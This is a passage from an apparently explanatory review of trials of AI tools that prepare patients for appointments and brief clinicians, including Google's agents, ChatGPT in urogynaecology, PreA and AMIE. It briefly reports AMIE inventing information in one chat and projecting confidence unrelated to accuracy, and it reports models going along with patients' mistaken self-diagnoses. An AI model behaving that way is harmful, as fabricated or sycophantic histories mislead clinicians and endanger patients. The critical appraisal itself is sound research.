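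The two groups also seem to differ in the visits they were preparing for. Specialist visits made up 35% of the agents' conversations and 23% of the control's, while new problems in primary care made up 12% and 22%. This difference may come partly from how the visits were labeled. A language model labeled each visit from the transcript, with instructions to infer the type where the user hadn't given it, so a new rash, for example, would count as a primary care visit. The agents had usually asked users which doctor they were seeing, but a control user seeing a dermatologist about a rash might never have mentioned the dermatologist, and the visit would then be labeled as primary care.

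In the analysis, users replied to the survey after 56% of control conversations and 53% of conversations with the agents. Missing replies could explain the result only if the link between not replying and feeling prepared differed greatly between the groups. Assuming control users who didn't reply felt as prepared as those who did, the gap would disappear only if as few as 38% of agent users who didn't reply felt prepared, about half the rate among those who replied.

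The clinicians reviewed only conversations that had covered everything the user wanted help with, and 42% of conversations ended before that point. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the ratings too favourable overall, but note that the dropout rate was similar in both groups. Still, some of the worst outcomes would be among the unfinished conversations. If Joan read early on that stress can cause breathlessness, felt better and closed the app, no clinician would have rated that conversation.

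The trial's registration offers less protection against selective reporting than it should. Google submitted it on 13 April 2026, almost five months after the trial began, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that copies entries from the public register. The registration gives the primary outcome as patients' own assessment of the experience, "such as satisfaction", but doesn't specify which survey question counts or what score would be a success. Still, the researchers are unlikely to have picked a question because its result happened to be favourable, since the results for all five survey questions pointed the same way.

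### Is 0.42 better than a question prompt list?

Researchers can convert two percentages into a standardised mean difference by assuming that feeling prepared is really a matter of degree, spread along a bell-shaped curve, and that a rating of 4 or 5 marks a cut-off on it. The conversion starts from the odds, meaning the share who felt prepared divided by the share who didn't:

Agents: 0.738 / 0.262 = 2.817

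Control: 0.570 / 0.430 = 1.326

Odds ratio: 2.817 / 1.326 ≈ 2.12

SMD ≈ ln(2.12) × √3/π ≈ 0.42

The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.69. The 0.42 isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 that the Cochrane review found for question prompt lists, so it doesn't show that AI works better. The 0.27 is based on how many questions patients actually asked, usually taken from recordings of consultations, whereas the 0.42 is based on how people felt about a chat they had just finished. Also, most of the older trials compared a list with a dummy leaflet or nothing, while Google compared one chatbot with another.

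The control group's 57% is also hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot. The plain version might have raised the share who felt prepared from 30% to 57%, or it might have had no effect.

### Patients and clinicians didn't agree about which chats were good

Tan and colleagues compared each patient's ratings with the clinician's ratings of the same conversation and found no significant correlation for any pair of questions. They conclude that satisfaction can't substitute for clinical quality and that evaluators need to measure both.

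The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.3, their threshold for a moderate link, so the test could miss a weak one. The ratings also had little room to vary. Every summary in this comparison got the top score for safety, so no correlation with safety could be calculated. Only one clinician rated each conversation, which adds noise.

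Even if the two ratings were weakly linked, a developer who watched only user ratings would have little warning if the tool started giving worse advice, and one who relied only on clinicians wouldn't learn that patients found the chat useless. The clinicians saw only the transcripts, so they could mark the tool down for never asking about medicines, but they couldn't tell if it asked and Joan forgot the ibuprofen. Checking a sample of chats against patients' records or a pharmacist's interview would catch some of those gaps.

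### ChatGPT in a urogynaecology clinic

Unlike Google's trial, a smaller American trial included a group with no chatbot. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomised 125 women at their first visit for prolapse, incontinence or other bladder symptoms. One group used ChatGPT-4o before seeing the doctor, another used it afterwards, and the third didn't use it. The primary measure was the women's doubt about their choice, scored on the Decisional Conflict Scale.

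Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and didn't differ between them immediately (P = 0.691) or three months later (P = 0.875). The women's understanding of their diagnosis and their satisfaction with the visit were also similar. About 3% of participants dropped out by three months, far fewer than in Google's trial.

This is a fair test of a very small intervention. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Urogynecologic Patients*, a copy of the registration, staff gave each woman a short introduction to ChatGPT, and she asked it about her main problem, with up to five follow-up messages. This was to take no more than five minutes. The replies were written at the reading level of an American 17-year-old, which is hard to follow in a waiting room. With about 42 women in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.61 or more, over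 twice the effect of question lists on question asking. Because conflict was already low, even a good tool could have reduced it only a little.

The trial rules out a large benefit from five minutes with ChatGPT, but leaves open whether a longer or better-designed chat would help. It recruited patients in the second half of 2024, when almost none of them had ever used a chatbot for a medical question. This made the comparison group close to chatbot-free, an advantage that other trials can't easily repeat. By the three-month survey, women in the two ChatGPT groups were more likely than the others to be using a chatbot at home (P = 0.011). The five-minute session seems to have started a habit, so the later survey compared groups with different amounts of chatbot use since the visit.

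The original plan registered five primary outcomes, reproduced in Syfrah (2024), including whether the patient and her doctor named the same diagnosis after the visit. That outcome is worth copying because it is easy to measure and would identify patients who went home still believing the chatbot's diagnosis over the doctor's.

### Calmer patients before prostate surgery

The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a trial in Shanghai of 268 men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. An AI system collected their questions, about 13 per man, and the men in the AI group received personalised answers in addition to a talk with the doctor. The doctors didn't know which men had received the answers.

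Afterwards the median anxiety score was 3.5 in the AI group and 6.5 in the control group, on a questionnaire where 5 is the usual threshold for mild anxiety. The talk with the doctor averaged 10.8 minutes in the AI group and 19.4 in the control group (the article prints "months", evidently a mistake). Doctors also rated their workload lower for the AI group.

Anxiety fell by more than one standard deviation, judging by the spread of the scores, while question lists have on average had almost no effect on it. Part of the difference may be real, because this system answered patients' questions, whereas a list leaves a frightened man with 13 of them, and men facing a known operation have questions that a machine can answer well. But the anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, covers the past two weeks, so it is an odd choice for measuring the effect of a conversation that has just taken place. The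 researchers also assigned patients by room. Men who share a room talk to each other and may share a doctor, so the result is less certain than it would be with 268 independent patients.

Some of the time saved may have gone into checking the AI's answers. The researchers say they hope to reduce "manual review" of those answers, which implies that staff were doing it.

Two related studies are less useful here because in both the AI took over part of the doctor's explanation. In *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, 75 people awaiting surgery for urinary stones learned about the operation from ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot or a urologist. With 25 people per group, the study could reliably detect only an SMD of about 0.8 or more. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* examined consent discussions before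 surgery, in which patients questioned a chatbot under a doctor's supervision. Patients asked 20 questions in total with a doctor alone, 39 with ChatGPT, and 52 with a version that looked up its answers in a set of documents. The reported statistics imply about 12 patients in each group. People may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't take up a surgeon's time with, but that doesn't mean they will ask the surgeon more questions.

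### Teaching people to use the chatbot

A tool's effect also depends on how well patients use it. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted a chatbot called P&P Care, but half first watched videos, each no longer than 30 seconds, on topics such as how to start and end the conversation.

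Evaluators scored each transcript for how well the person understood their own health needs, without knowing which group the person was in. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, a standardized mean difference of about 0.54. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), which is encouraging for someone of Joan's age. Rural participants gained less than urban ones.

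The effect was much smaller when participants rated how useful the chatbot's report would be for talking to a doctor, which was the question closest to a real appointment. The averages were 4.18 and 4.06, an SMD of about 0.14. The larger figure comes from scoring the same conversations that the videos had coached people to have, so it probably overstates how much better they would do in a clinic. No participant saw a doctor as part of the trial. The researchers had wanted a usual-care group but dropped it because, they said, doctors were in short supply and those they approached were reluctant to record their consultations. Li and colleagues also report that the chatbot's answers were 100% safe and free of invented content, but a perfect score over a corpus of 21,202 turns makes the checking look lenient.

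### What happened in the consulting room

None of these trials of AI preparation tools recorded appointments to see whether preparation had changed them, as Brown and colleagues had done with 60 cancer patients in the 1990s. Without recordings, the trials can't show whether patients asked better questions, whether doctors dealt with their concerns, or whether more of them left with the right diagnosis. The Shanghai researchers timed the conversation, and the Sichuan researchers counted prescriptions and tests. Their results show that preparation can change what doctors do, but not whether the change was good for the patient.

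Google's two-week survey comes closest to measuring what happened at the visit, but it relied on patients' memories and reached very few patients. Almost the same share of patients in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared, but the interval around the difference runs from about 26 percentage points in favour of the control chatbot to 31 in favour of the agents.

Continuing the trial to its registered target of 40,000 participants wouldn't fix this. At the same rate of loss, only about 90 control users would have a visit to report, enough to detect a difference of roughly 16 points in whether people raised their topics. Recruiting through an app works well for studying chats, but it leaves few users with an appointment to study. Clinics that offer the tool when patients book, as the Sichuan hospital did, know when each visit will happen and could ask permission to record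 it.

For now, the best evidence of what happens in appointments comes from patients' own diaries. *More than Decision Support* (2026) studied people using language models over the course of their care. One patient with gum disease wrote that she had prepared three questions from the model's suggestions: which material to choose for a crown, how chewing would feel after the procedure, and whether the tooth would discolour. Other participants described turning to the model during the appointment to keep their questions in order. Her questions are good and specific, and a printed list might well miss them. But the participants were all using the models and reporting on themselves, so the diaries can't show what they would have asked without one.

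## What happens when the AI takes the history and briefs the clinician?

Consultations get shorter and doctors like the reports, but nobody has yet shown that patients are more likely to get the right diagnosis when the AI has briefed their doctor. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. The Chinese trial of PreA had a control group but didn't check whether the specialists' diagnoses were correct. The Boston study of AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, had no control group, though it did look up each patient's diagnosis eight weeks later.

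### How PreA takes a history

Many patients at the two hospitals in the PreA trial go straight to a specialist without seeing a family doctor, so they arrive without a referral letter. Tao and colleagues built PreA to produce one.

The chatbot works in two stages. In the first, it asks questions and the patient answers by voice or text. It simplifies its wording for people who read poorly. The researchers aimed for eight to ten exchanges because patients and staff wanted something quick. In a pilot, they roughly halved the length of the chat, to under four minutes, by focusing on the questions that family doctors thought most productive.

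In the second stage, after the questions, the model lists one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. Joan's report might list anxiety, with her stress at work as evidence for it and her swollen ankles as evidence against it. The researchers included the opposing evidence partly to reduce anchoring. They also had specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the clinical notes.

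The report has nine parts, from the patient's details and main complaint to treatment recommendations and a short summary. Specialists spent 15 seconds on it, enough to read about 60 words at an ordinary pace. Most of the report probably went unread, and evidence against a diagnosis helps only doctors who read that far. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists rated PreA useful for their decisions. Of those, 56 picked the history as a valuable feature and 63 picked the suggested diagnoses, the most common choice. The suggested diagnoses are also the part most likely to mislead doctors when wrong.

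PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with detailed instructions and no extra training on medical conversations. The researchers had also trained a copy on 515 consultations they recorded in rural clinics and city health centres, and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. The trained copy gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggested no tests in 39% when the patient needed them. Experts rated its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, against 4.67 for the version without the training. The trained copy reproduced the omissions of hurried doctors, because the recordings came from clinics where consultations averaged between one and a half and four minutes.

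### Less time with the doctor, more time for the patient

Staff approached people in the hospitals' waiting rooms between February and April 2025. About a fifth of those who took part were relatives or carers answering for a patient. Of the 2,138 people randomised, 69 dropped out or had to leave the trial, split almost equally across the three groups. The researchers analysed the other 2,069.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Difference |
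|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min | −1.27 min |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 min | none | +3.51 min |
| Patient's total time | 6.65 min | 4.41 min | +2.24 min |
| Care coordination, rated by the specialist (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | +1.96 |
| Ease of communication, rated by the patient (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | +0.55 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by the patient | 3.87 | 3.36 | +0.51 |
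| Doctor's personal regard, rated by the patient | 4.02 | 3.43 | +0.59 |
| Satisfaction, rated by the patient | 3.99 | 3.41 | +0.58 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% interval 22.7% to 34.8%), and shorter in every age, income and education group. The third group, who used PreA with a medical assistant's help, got almost identical results, with consultations of 3.17 minutes. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tool can run without staff. The results support this for consultation time and ratings, but the trial didn't test whether an assistant would have caught dangerous mistakes.

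Including the chat, PreA patients spent about 50% more time than control patients. The extra time was little burden in this trial because the average wait to see these specialists was about 34 minutes, and patients could use the chatbot during it. Joan would be chatting at home on Wednesday evening, so she would be giving up her own time.

The hospitals seem to have used the time saved to see more people, but that can explain only part of the increase. Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for colleagues who weren't taking part, matched by specialty, seniority and shift. PreA saved specialists about 1.1 minutes per patient, counting reading time, and 1,380 patients used it, or about 12 per specialist. Even if a specialist saw all 12 in one shift, that would free about 13 minutes, enough for three of the 3.8 extra patients observed. If the 12 were spread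 over several shifts, the time saved explains less. The interval around the increase is wide (3% to 27%), so chance could account for the rest, but the doctors who agreed to join may also have been faster to begin with.

### What an age-and-sex report does to the ratings

For "care coordination", specialists rated how much the report they were given helped, not how well the hospital coordinated the patient's care, as the name suggests. For control patients, the report contained only age and sex, which a doctor can usually see anyway, so a low rating was almost certain.

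The standard deviations were 0.90 and 0.95, so the effect size is:

SMD = (3.69 − 1.73) / 0.925 ≈ 2.1

That is almost eight times the effect of question prompt lists on the number of questions patients ask. Almost any accurate one-page history would have been much better than the control report.

The comparison is still fair to usual care, because patients at these hospitals normally bring nothing. It shows a hospital choosing between PreA and nothing that its doctors would like to have a history. It doesn't show whether PreA is better than a paper form that patients fill in while they wait, which costs almost nothing and can't suggest a wrong diagnosis. It also doesn't show whether the suggested diagnoses added anything to the history. Testing that would take a summary-only group like the one in the Cornell and Hong Kong trial.

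Basu (2026), a physician in San Francisco, makes the same point about the comparator in a commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Basu also objects to the researchers' description of the rise from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase, calling the denominator arbitrary. The scale runs from 1 to 5. If the researchers had labelled the same five answers 0 to 4, the averages would have been 0.73 and 2.69, and the same 1.96-point difference would have been a 268% increase.

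### Basu's other criticisms, and the researchers' defence

Basu's most serious criticism of the design is that two of the three primary outcomes are ratings by patients and specialists who could tell which patients had used PreA. Tao and colleagues had already discussed this limitation and gave three reasons to worry less about it: the objective and subjective results pointed in the same direction, doctors' notes didn't differ between groups, and control consultations were about as long as usual.

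The agreement between the objective and subjective results is weak support, because the objective result is a shorter consultation, which doesn't show that patients' higher ratings were accurate. The ratings in the table look like a general rise. Patients scored their doctors 0.5 to 0.6 points higher on communication, attentiveness, regard and satisfaction, although the doctors had spent over a quarter less time with them. A doctor who already knows the patient's history may well seem more attentive, but patients might also rate everything half a point higher because they have just been given something new and interesting.

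The argument from normal consultation times is stronger. It makes it unlikely that specialists inflated the time saving by taking longer than usual with control patients, but they may still have hurried with patients who had used the tool. Basu regards consultation length as the most robust of the primary outcomes because it came from hospital and platform records. The timing was objective, but the specialist decided when to stop and knew that the patient had used a tool meant to save time.

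Basu considers the failure to detect a difference in the notes weaker evidence than a record of whether doctors adopted, changed or rejected the suggestions. The lack of a detected difference also has little to do with how patients and doctors filled in their ratings.

Higher-income patients didn't report that doctors were significantly more attentive after PreA, a result that deserves more discussion than the paper gives it. People attending children's clinics didn't either, but the two groups there had only 47 and 39 people, too few to detect the average effect reliably. The higher-income groups had 145 and 169, which should have been plenty. The higher-income result may be chance, since the researchers examined many subgroups. Or better-off patients may already have had their doctors' attention, or may have minded the shorter visit more.

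The researchers can't answer Basu's broadest criticism because the trial didn't check diagnoses against a reference standard or measure repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis or adverse events. These missing data matter even more because the consultations were already among the shortest in the world.

In Tao and colleagues' study, blinded experts rated PreA's reports well above the specialists' own notes, with 4.49 against 2.49 for diagnosis and 4.73 against 2.93 for the history. Basu points out that the comparison included cases where the specialist had written nothing. About 30% of notes had no diagnosis. If raters gave those the minimum score of 1, the notes that did contain a diagnosis averaged about 3.1, and the gap shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4. The remaining gap is mostly because software wrote its reports without time pressure, while doctors typed their notes between patients.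 PreA's reports are more complete, which is useful, but that doesn't make them more often right.

Basu also notes that Tencent's WeChat AI group supplied technical support and that the team is discussing commercial licences for PreA. Basu doesn't think this undermines the findings, but a closed product is harder for others to test.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran the AMIE study at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. The study first came out as a preprint, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version for Google in October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

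The chat has five phases. AMIE first asks for the main complaint, then takes a history, choosing each question according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information still missing. Next it summarises the story and invites corrections, at which point Joan could notice that her ibuprofen was missing. It then presents possible diagnoses, worded as things to discuss with the clinician, and finally answers questions. Physicians who later reviewed the transcripts judged the medication history inadequate in one of 98 cases. However, AMIE had no access to medical records, so it could only pass on what the patient typed.

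The participants differed from the clinic's usual patients. They had to have a single complaint that triage staff didn't consider an emergency, speak English as their main language, and own a computer, not just a phone. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health. The clinic booked 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of those patients, 140 agreed to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished one and 98 went on to see a clinician. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50.

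A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen. No physician stopped a chat under the study's safety rules. After each chat, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The preprint describes three such interventions: a question to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, and a correction after AMIE mistook a past operation for a future one.

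The *Lancet* version reports more corrections. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that physicians added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of up to six chats, twice the preprint's figure. A broader definition of a correction may explain the increase. With 98 patients, a count of six is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%.

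Because of these conversations, the study tested AMIE together with a doctor. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the results therefore can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. The researchers' wording has also become more cautious. In the preprint, they looked ahead to AI agents assessing some patients on their own, but in the *Lancet* version they wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

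### How often the right diagnosis was on the list

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, counting a match if the list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Patients | Share | 95% interval |
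|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 55 of 98 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| In the top three | 73 of 98 | 75% | 65% to 82% |
| Anywhere on the list (up to seven) | 88 of 98 | 90% | 82% to 94% |

How useful this is depends on how the clinician uses the list. A list that includes the final diagnosis nine times in ten is a useful reminder of what to consider, although for common complaints, seven guesses are fairly likely to include the right one. A hurried clinician may read only the top diagnosis, which differed from the final one in 43 of 98 cases.

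AMIE's stated confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell accurate lists of diagnoses from inaccurate ones. The model estimated probabilities for its diagnoses throughout the conversation, and its confidence rose whether or not it was getting closer to the right answer. Conversations that ended with an accurate list were usually more accurate from the first exchange and improved with further questions, while the others didn't improve.

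The researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through, after 50 chats, because the system had become too slow. The percentages in the table average over both models. Newer models would probably do better, but a clinic can't tell from these results how much better.

### AMIE against the clinicians

The researchers also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Three physicians rated each case without being told which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's. To hide the source, the researchers cut the two lists of diagnoses to the same length and used a language model to put the plans into a common format.

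Ratings of AMIE and the clinicians didn't differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses (P = 0.6) or for the appropriateness (P = 0.1) and safety (P = 1.0) of the plans. Clinicians did better on practicality (P = 0.003) and cost (P = 0.004). This isn't surprising, because AMIE couldn't examine patients or see their records, which tends to lead to longer lists of possible diagnoses and more tests. With 98 pairs, finding no significant difference on the other measures doesn't establish that the two were equally good.

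The blinding worked less well than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters correctly guessed the source in "only 59%" of cases, but that percentage includes cases in which the raters made no guess. They guessed in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right (0.59 / 0.84), well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Raters who recognised the source could have favoured either side, and the direction of any bias is unknown.

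A bigger problem is that the clinicians received AMIE's output before the visit. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the clinicians an advantage. The study also never measured how good the clinicians were without AMIE. If some of them copied ideas from its list, that alone would make the two sets of diagnoses look alike. The management plans are a little more independent because no clinician saw AMIE's plan, but a clinician who accepts a suggested diagnosis will usually plan for it.

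### Did the clinicians use it?

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of these they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary, mostly a matter of logistics, because staff had to email the documents separately from the medical record. In the other 44:

- **Preparation.** Clinicians found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 visits (75%) and somewhat unhelpful in four.
- **Harm.** They rated it somewhat harmful in one. Hits Radio reports that this was a patient who became anxious after the chatbot listed a possible cancer.
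- **Behaviour.** In 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did, in 18% they thought it hadn't, and in the rest they couldn't decide or didn't answer.

The 57% comes to about 25 visits. If the clinicians who returned no survey behaved like those who did, clinicians thought their behaviour may have changed in about 42% of all visits, since 73% read the documents and 57% of those reported a possible change. These are the clinicians' own guesses, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. The survey also didn't measure whether the changes were for the better. A clinician who orders a needed heart test because of the list and one who skips it because the list began with anxiety would both tick "probably yes".

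In interviews, the ten clinicians who saw the most participants said their visits shifted from gathering information to checking it. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some also complained that the documents arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice. Checking is quicker, but it starts from somebody else's account. A doctor who asks Joan "So this comes on when you're stressed?" will learn less about her ankles than one who asks what has been happening. The physicians who had supervised the chats also warned about this kind of anchoring.

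### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the result of a test feeds into the standard used to judge it, which makes the test seem more accurate than it is. Doctors have long known this problem from studies of blood tests and scans, where the remedy is to hide the result from whoever decides the true diagnosis.

The AMIE researchers blinded the three reviewers but couldn't remove AMIE's influence from the charts they read. Suppose AMIE had put anxiety at the top of Joan's list. Her clinician reads the list, finds her tense, and writes "anxiety" in the chart without ordering tests. Joan cancels her follow-up and sees no clinician for two months. The reviewers then find one diagnosis in the chart, with nothing to contradict it, and record anxiety as the correct diagnosis. AMIE gets credit for ranking it first, although Joan still has heart failure.

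This could happen only where nothing later corrected the chart, so the number of confirmed diagnoses matters. Tests such as scans or laboratory work confirmed 46 of the 98 diagnoses. The other 52 had no such confirmation, and many of those depended on the judgement of the clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those 52 than in the 46, but the difference was not statistically significant. Incorporation bias would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that conditions such as a sore throat or a strained back rarely need a test and are also easy to diagnose from a chat.

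Suppose that in ten of the 52 cases the clinician had taken a wrong diagnosis from the top of AMIE's list. Correcting those ten would lower AMIE's first-place score from 55 to 45 of 98 (56% to 46%) and its whole-list score from 90% to as low as 80%. Ten is an invented number, and probably too high, given how many urgent care complaints are simple. The real number cannot be determined from the study.

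Diagnoses confirmed by a test are safer, but they aren't fully independent either. A positive result is evidence whoever suggested the test. However, the list can influence which tests the clinician orders. If it leads them to focus on the lungs, they may find a chest infection but miss heart failure.

The 16 visits in which the clinician hadn't read the documents don't offer a clean comparison. There are too few of them, and the patients had seen AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and could have told the clinician what was on it. To get an independent diagnosis, a study has to keep the list from both patient and clinician for some patients, at least until the clinician has written down their own diagnosis.

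## Can a wrong pre-visit framing mislead the clinician?

A wrong pre-visit framing can probably mislead the clinician, though nobody has yet shown this with an AI summary in a real clinic. Emergency doctors test less for one illness when a note written before they see the patient names another, and physicians often follow wrong AI advice in experiments. Those experiments also show that AI advice improves diagnosis on average, so an evaluation that reports only the overall result can miss the cases where the advice misled someone.

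### From the first line to the diagnosis

Suppose Joan's intake tool sends a summary that begins "Breathless on stairs for two months, under stress at work, likely anxiety". The doctor reads it before she comes in, so anxiety is already the leading explanation. The doctor asks about sleep, worry and work, and Joan reports problems with all three. Neither of them mentions her ankles or her painkillers. The doctor orders a thyroid test, since an overactive thyroid can look like anxiety, but no heart test. The result is normal and the doctor writes "anxiety" in the record. The doctor checked the explanation only by looking for things that would fit it.

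Even if the ankles come up, the starting point still matters. Suppose the doctor would normally put the chance of heart failure at 30% in someone like Joan, but puts it at 10% after reading the summary. Suppose also that swollen ankles are three times as common in breathless patients with heart failure as in those without. (All these figures are invented.) The new odds are the old odds multiplied by three:

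Without the summary: 0.30 / 0.70 × 3 ≈ 1.29, a 56% chance

With the summary: 0.10 / 0.90 × 3 ≈ 0.33, a 25% chance

With the same ankles, heart failure is the most likely explanation in one case and a remote possibility in the other. Starting with a lower probability of heart failure would be sensible if the summary contained real evidence against it, but here it contained only Joan's own guess.

### Anchoring, automation bias and selective facts

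The doctor in this example anchored on anxiety, but a summary can also mislead through automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines this as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. If the summary lists a blood pressure tablet as Joan's only medicine and the doctor relies on it instead of asking about others, that is automation bias.

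A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Joan's summary could report the stress, the poor sleep and the trouble on the stairs, but omit the ankles. If the doctor went through it with her line by line, she would confirm all of it.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one problem can miss another. Comparing summaries with patients' records would catch the wrong medicine list but probably not the omitted information about the ankles. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's suggestions gives a doctor some protection from anchoring on them, but none from a selective history, because the diagnosis would rest on the same selected facts.

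### When the patient is already convinced

The wrong explanation can also start with the patient, if Joan has decided that her trouble is nerves and tells her story to fit. An intake tool could correct this by asking about what she leaves out, but language models tend to go along with the patient's account. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined how models handle false assumptions in patients' questions. Physicians who reviewed the answers found that when a patient assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the model discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases with simulated patients. Ordinary conversation changed accuracy by no more than six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the simulated patient's thinking was biased.

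These results come from simulated patients and written questions, and an intake tool instructed to take a full history might do better. If it doesn't, the doctor will see Joan's guess presented as the tool's suggestion.

### A few words on an emergency record

The closest real-world evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals, where a nurse records a reason for each emergency visit before the doctor sees the patient. This note is much shorter than an AI summary. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits by people with known heart failure who came in short of breath. The nurse's entry named heart failure in about 4% of visits and gave only a reason such as "shortness of breath" in the rest.

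Heart failure could explain the breathlessness of any of these patients, but so could a blood clot in the lung, which is dangerous and needs different treatment.

| | Heart failure named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
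| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots, and in effect compared visits to the same doctor. Doctors looked harder for heart failure, and they looked for clots less often and later, which is the pattern anchoring would produce.

The last row shows that patients with the heart failure label were about as likely to have a clot as patients without it. Doctors would be right to test the labelled patients less if they had fewer clots. The interval around the 30-day difference is compatible with a risk of 0.9% to 1.5% in the labelled group. Testing was about a third lower in that group, so even a 0.9% risk would explain only part of the gap. If less testing left some clots undiscovered, the true risk in the labelled group was higher than the table shows.

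The evidence of delayed diagnosis is weaker than the study's size suggests. About 4,430 visits had the label. Before adjustment, emergency departments diagnosed a clot in 0.05% of them, or about two patients, compared with about 11 expected at the rate in the other visits. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether the delay harmed anyone.

The researchers can't rule out that the patients, rather than the nurses' notes, anchored the doctors. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. In that case, the framing would again reach the doctor through the patient, and a summary would make the problem worse only by repeating the patient's view. Nurses may also have known things that the records didn't show, such as swelling in both legs. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (Ly and Song, 2023), a reply to critics, the researchers agree that controlled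 experiments would be useful.

All the patients in this study had heart failure, so every label was true. The study is evidence about framing by selecting true facts, and it can't show what a false label would do. An AI summary is also longer than a nurse's few words. The extra detail might give the doctor more reasons to think of a clot, or might make the first explanation more convincing.

### Actors who asked for a drug

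A patient's words alone can change a consultation, as an experiment with actors shows. For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 American doctors. The actors played patients with either major depression or adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by circumstances. The researchers randomly assigned them to ask for an advertised drug by name, ask for medicine in general, or make no request.

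Among actors portraying patients with adjustment disorder, about 55% of those who asked for the antidepressant Paxil received an antidepressant, compared with 10% of those who described the same symptoms but made no request, according to the consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. *Actor Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that doctors also recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the actors with adjustment disorder who asked for medicine and 18% of those who didn't.

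When actors portrayed major depression, asking for medicine probably helped, because the idea they brought to the doctor was right. Doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 88% of these actors when they asked for medicine and 65% when they didn't, so without a request doctors missed about a third of the patients they should have recognised.

The experiment isolates the effect of a request because the actors' symptoms stayed the same. A patient who is convinced of a diagnosis may also describe their symptoms differently, which would probably mislead a doctor more. But a doctor can give in to a request without believing the patient is ill, and may then record a diagnosis to justify the prescription. A patient who suggests anxiety puts less pressure on the doctor than one who asks for Paxil.

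### Physicians given wrong AI advice

The experiments with AI advice are less like real clinical practice, but the researchers knew which advice was wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations, but not in the other 120.

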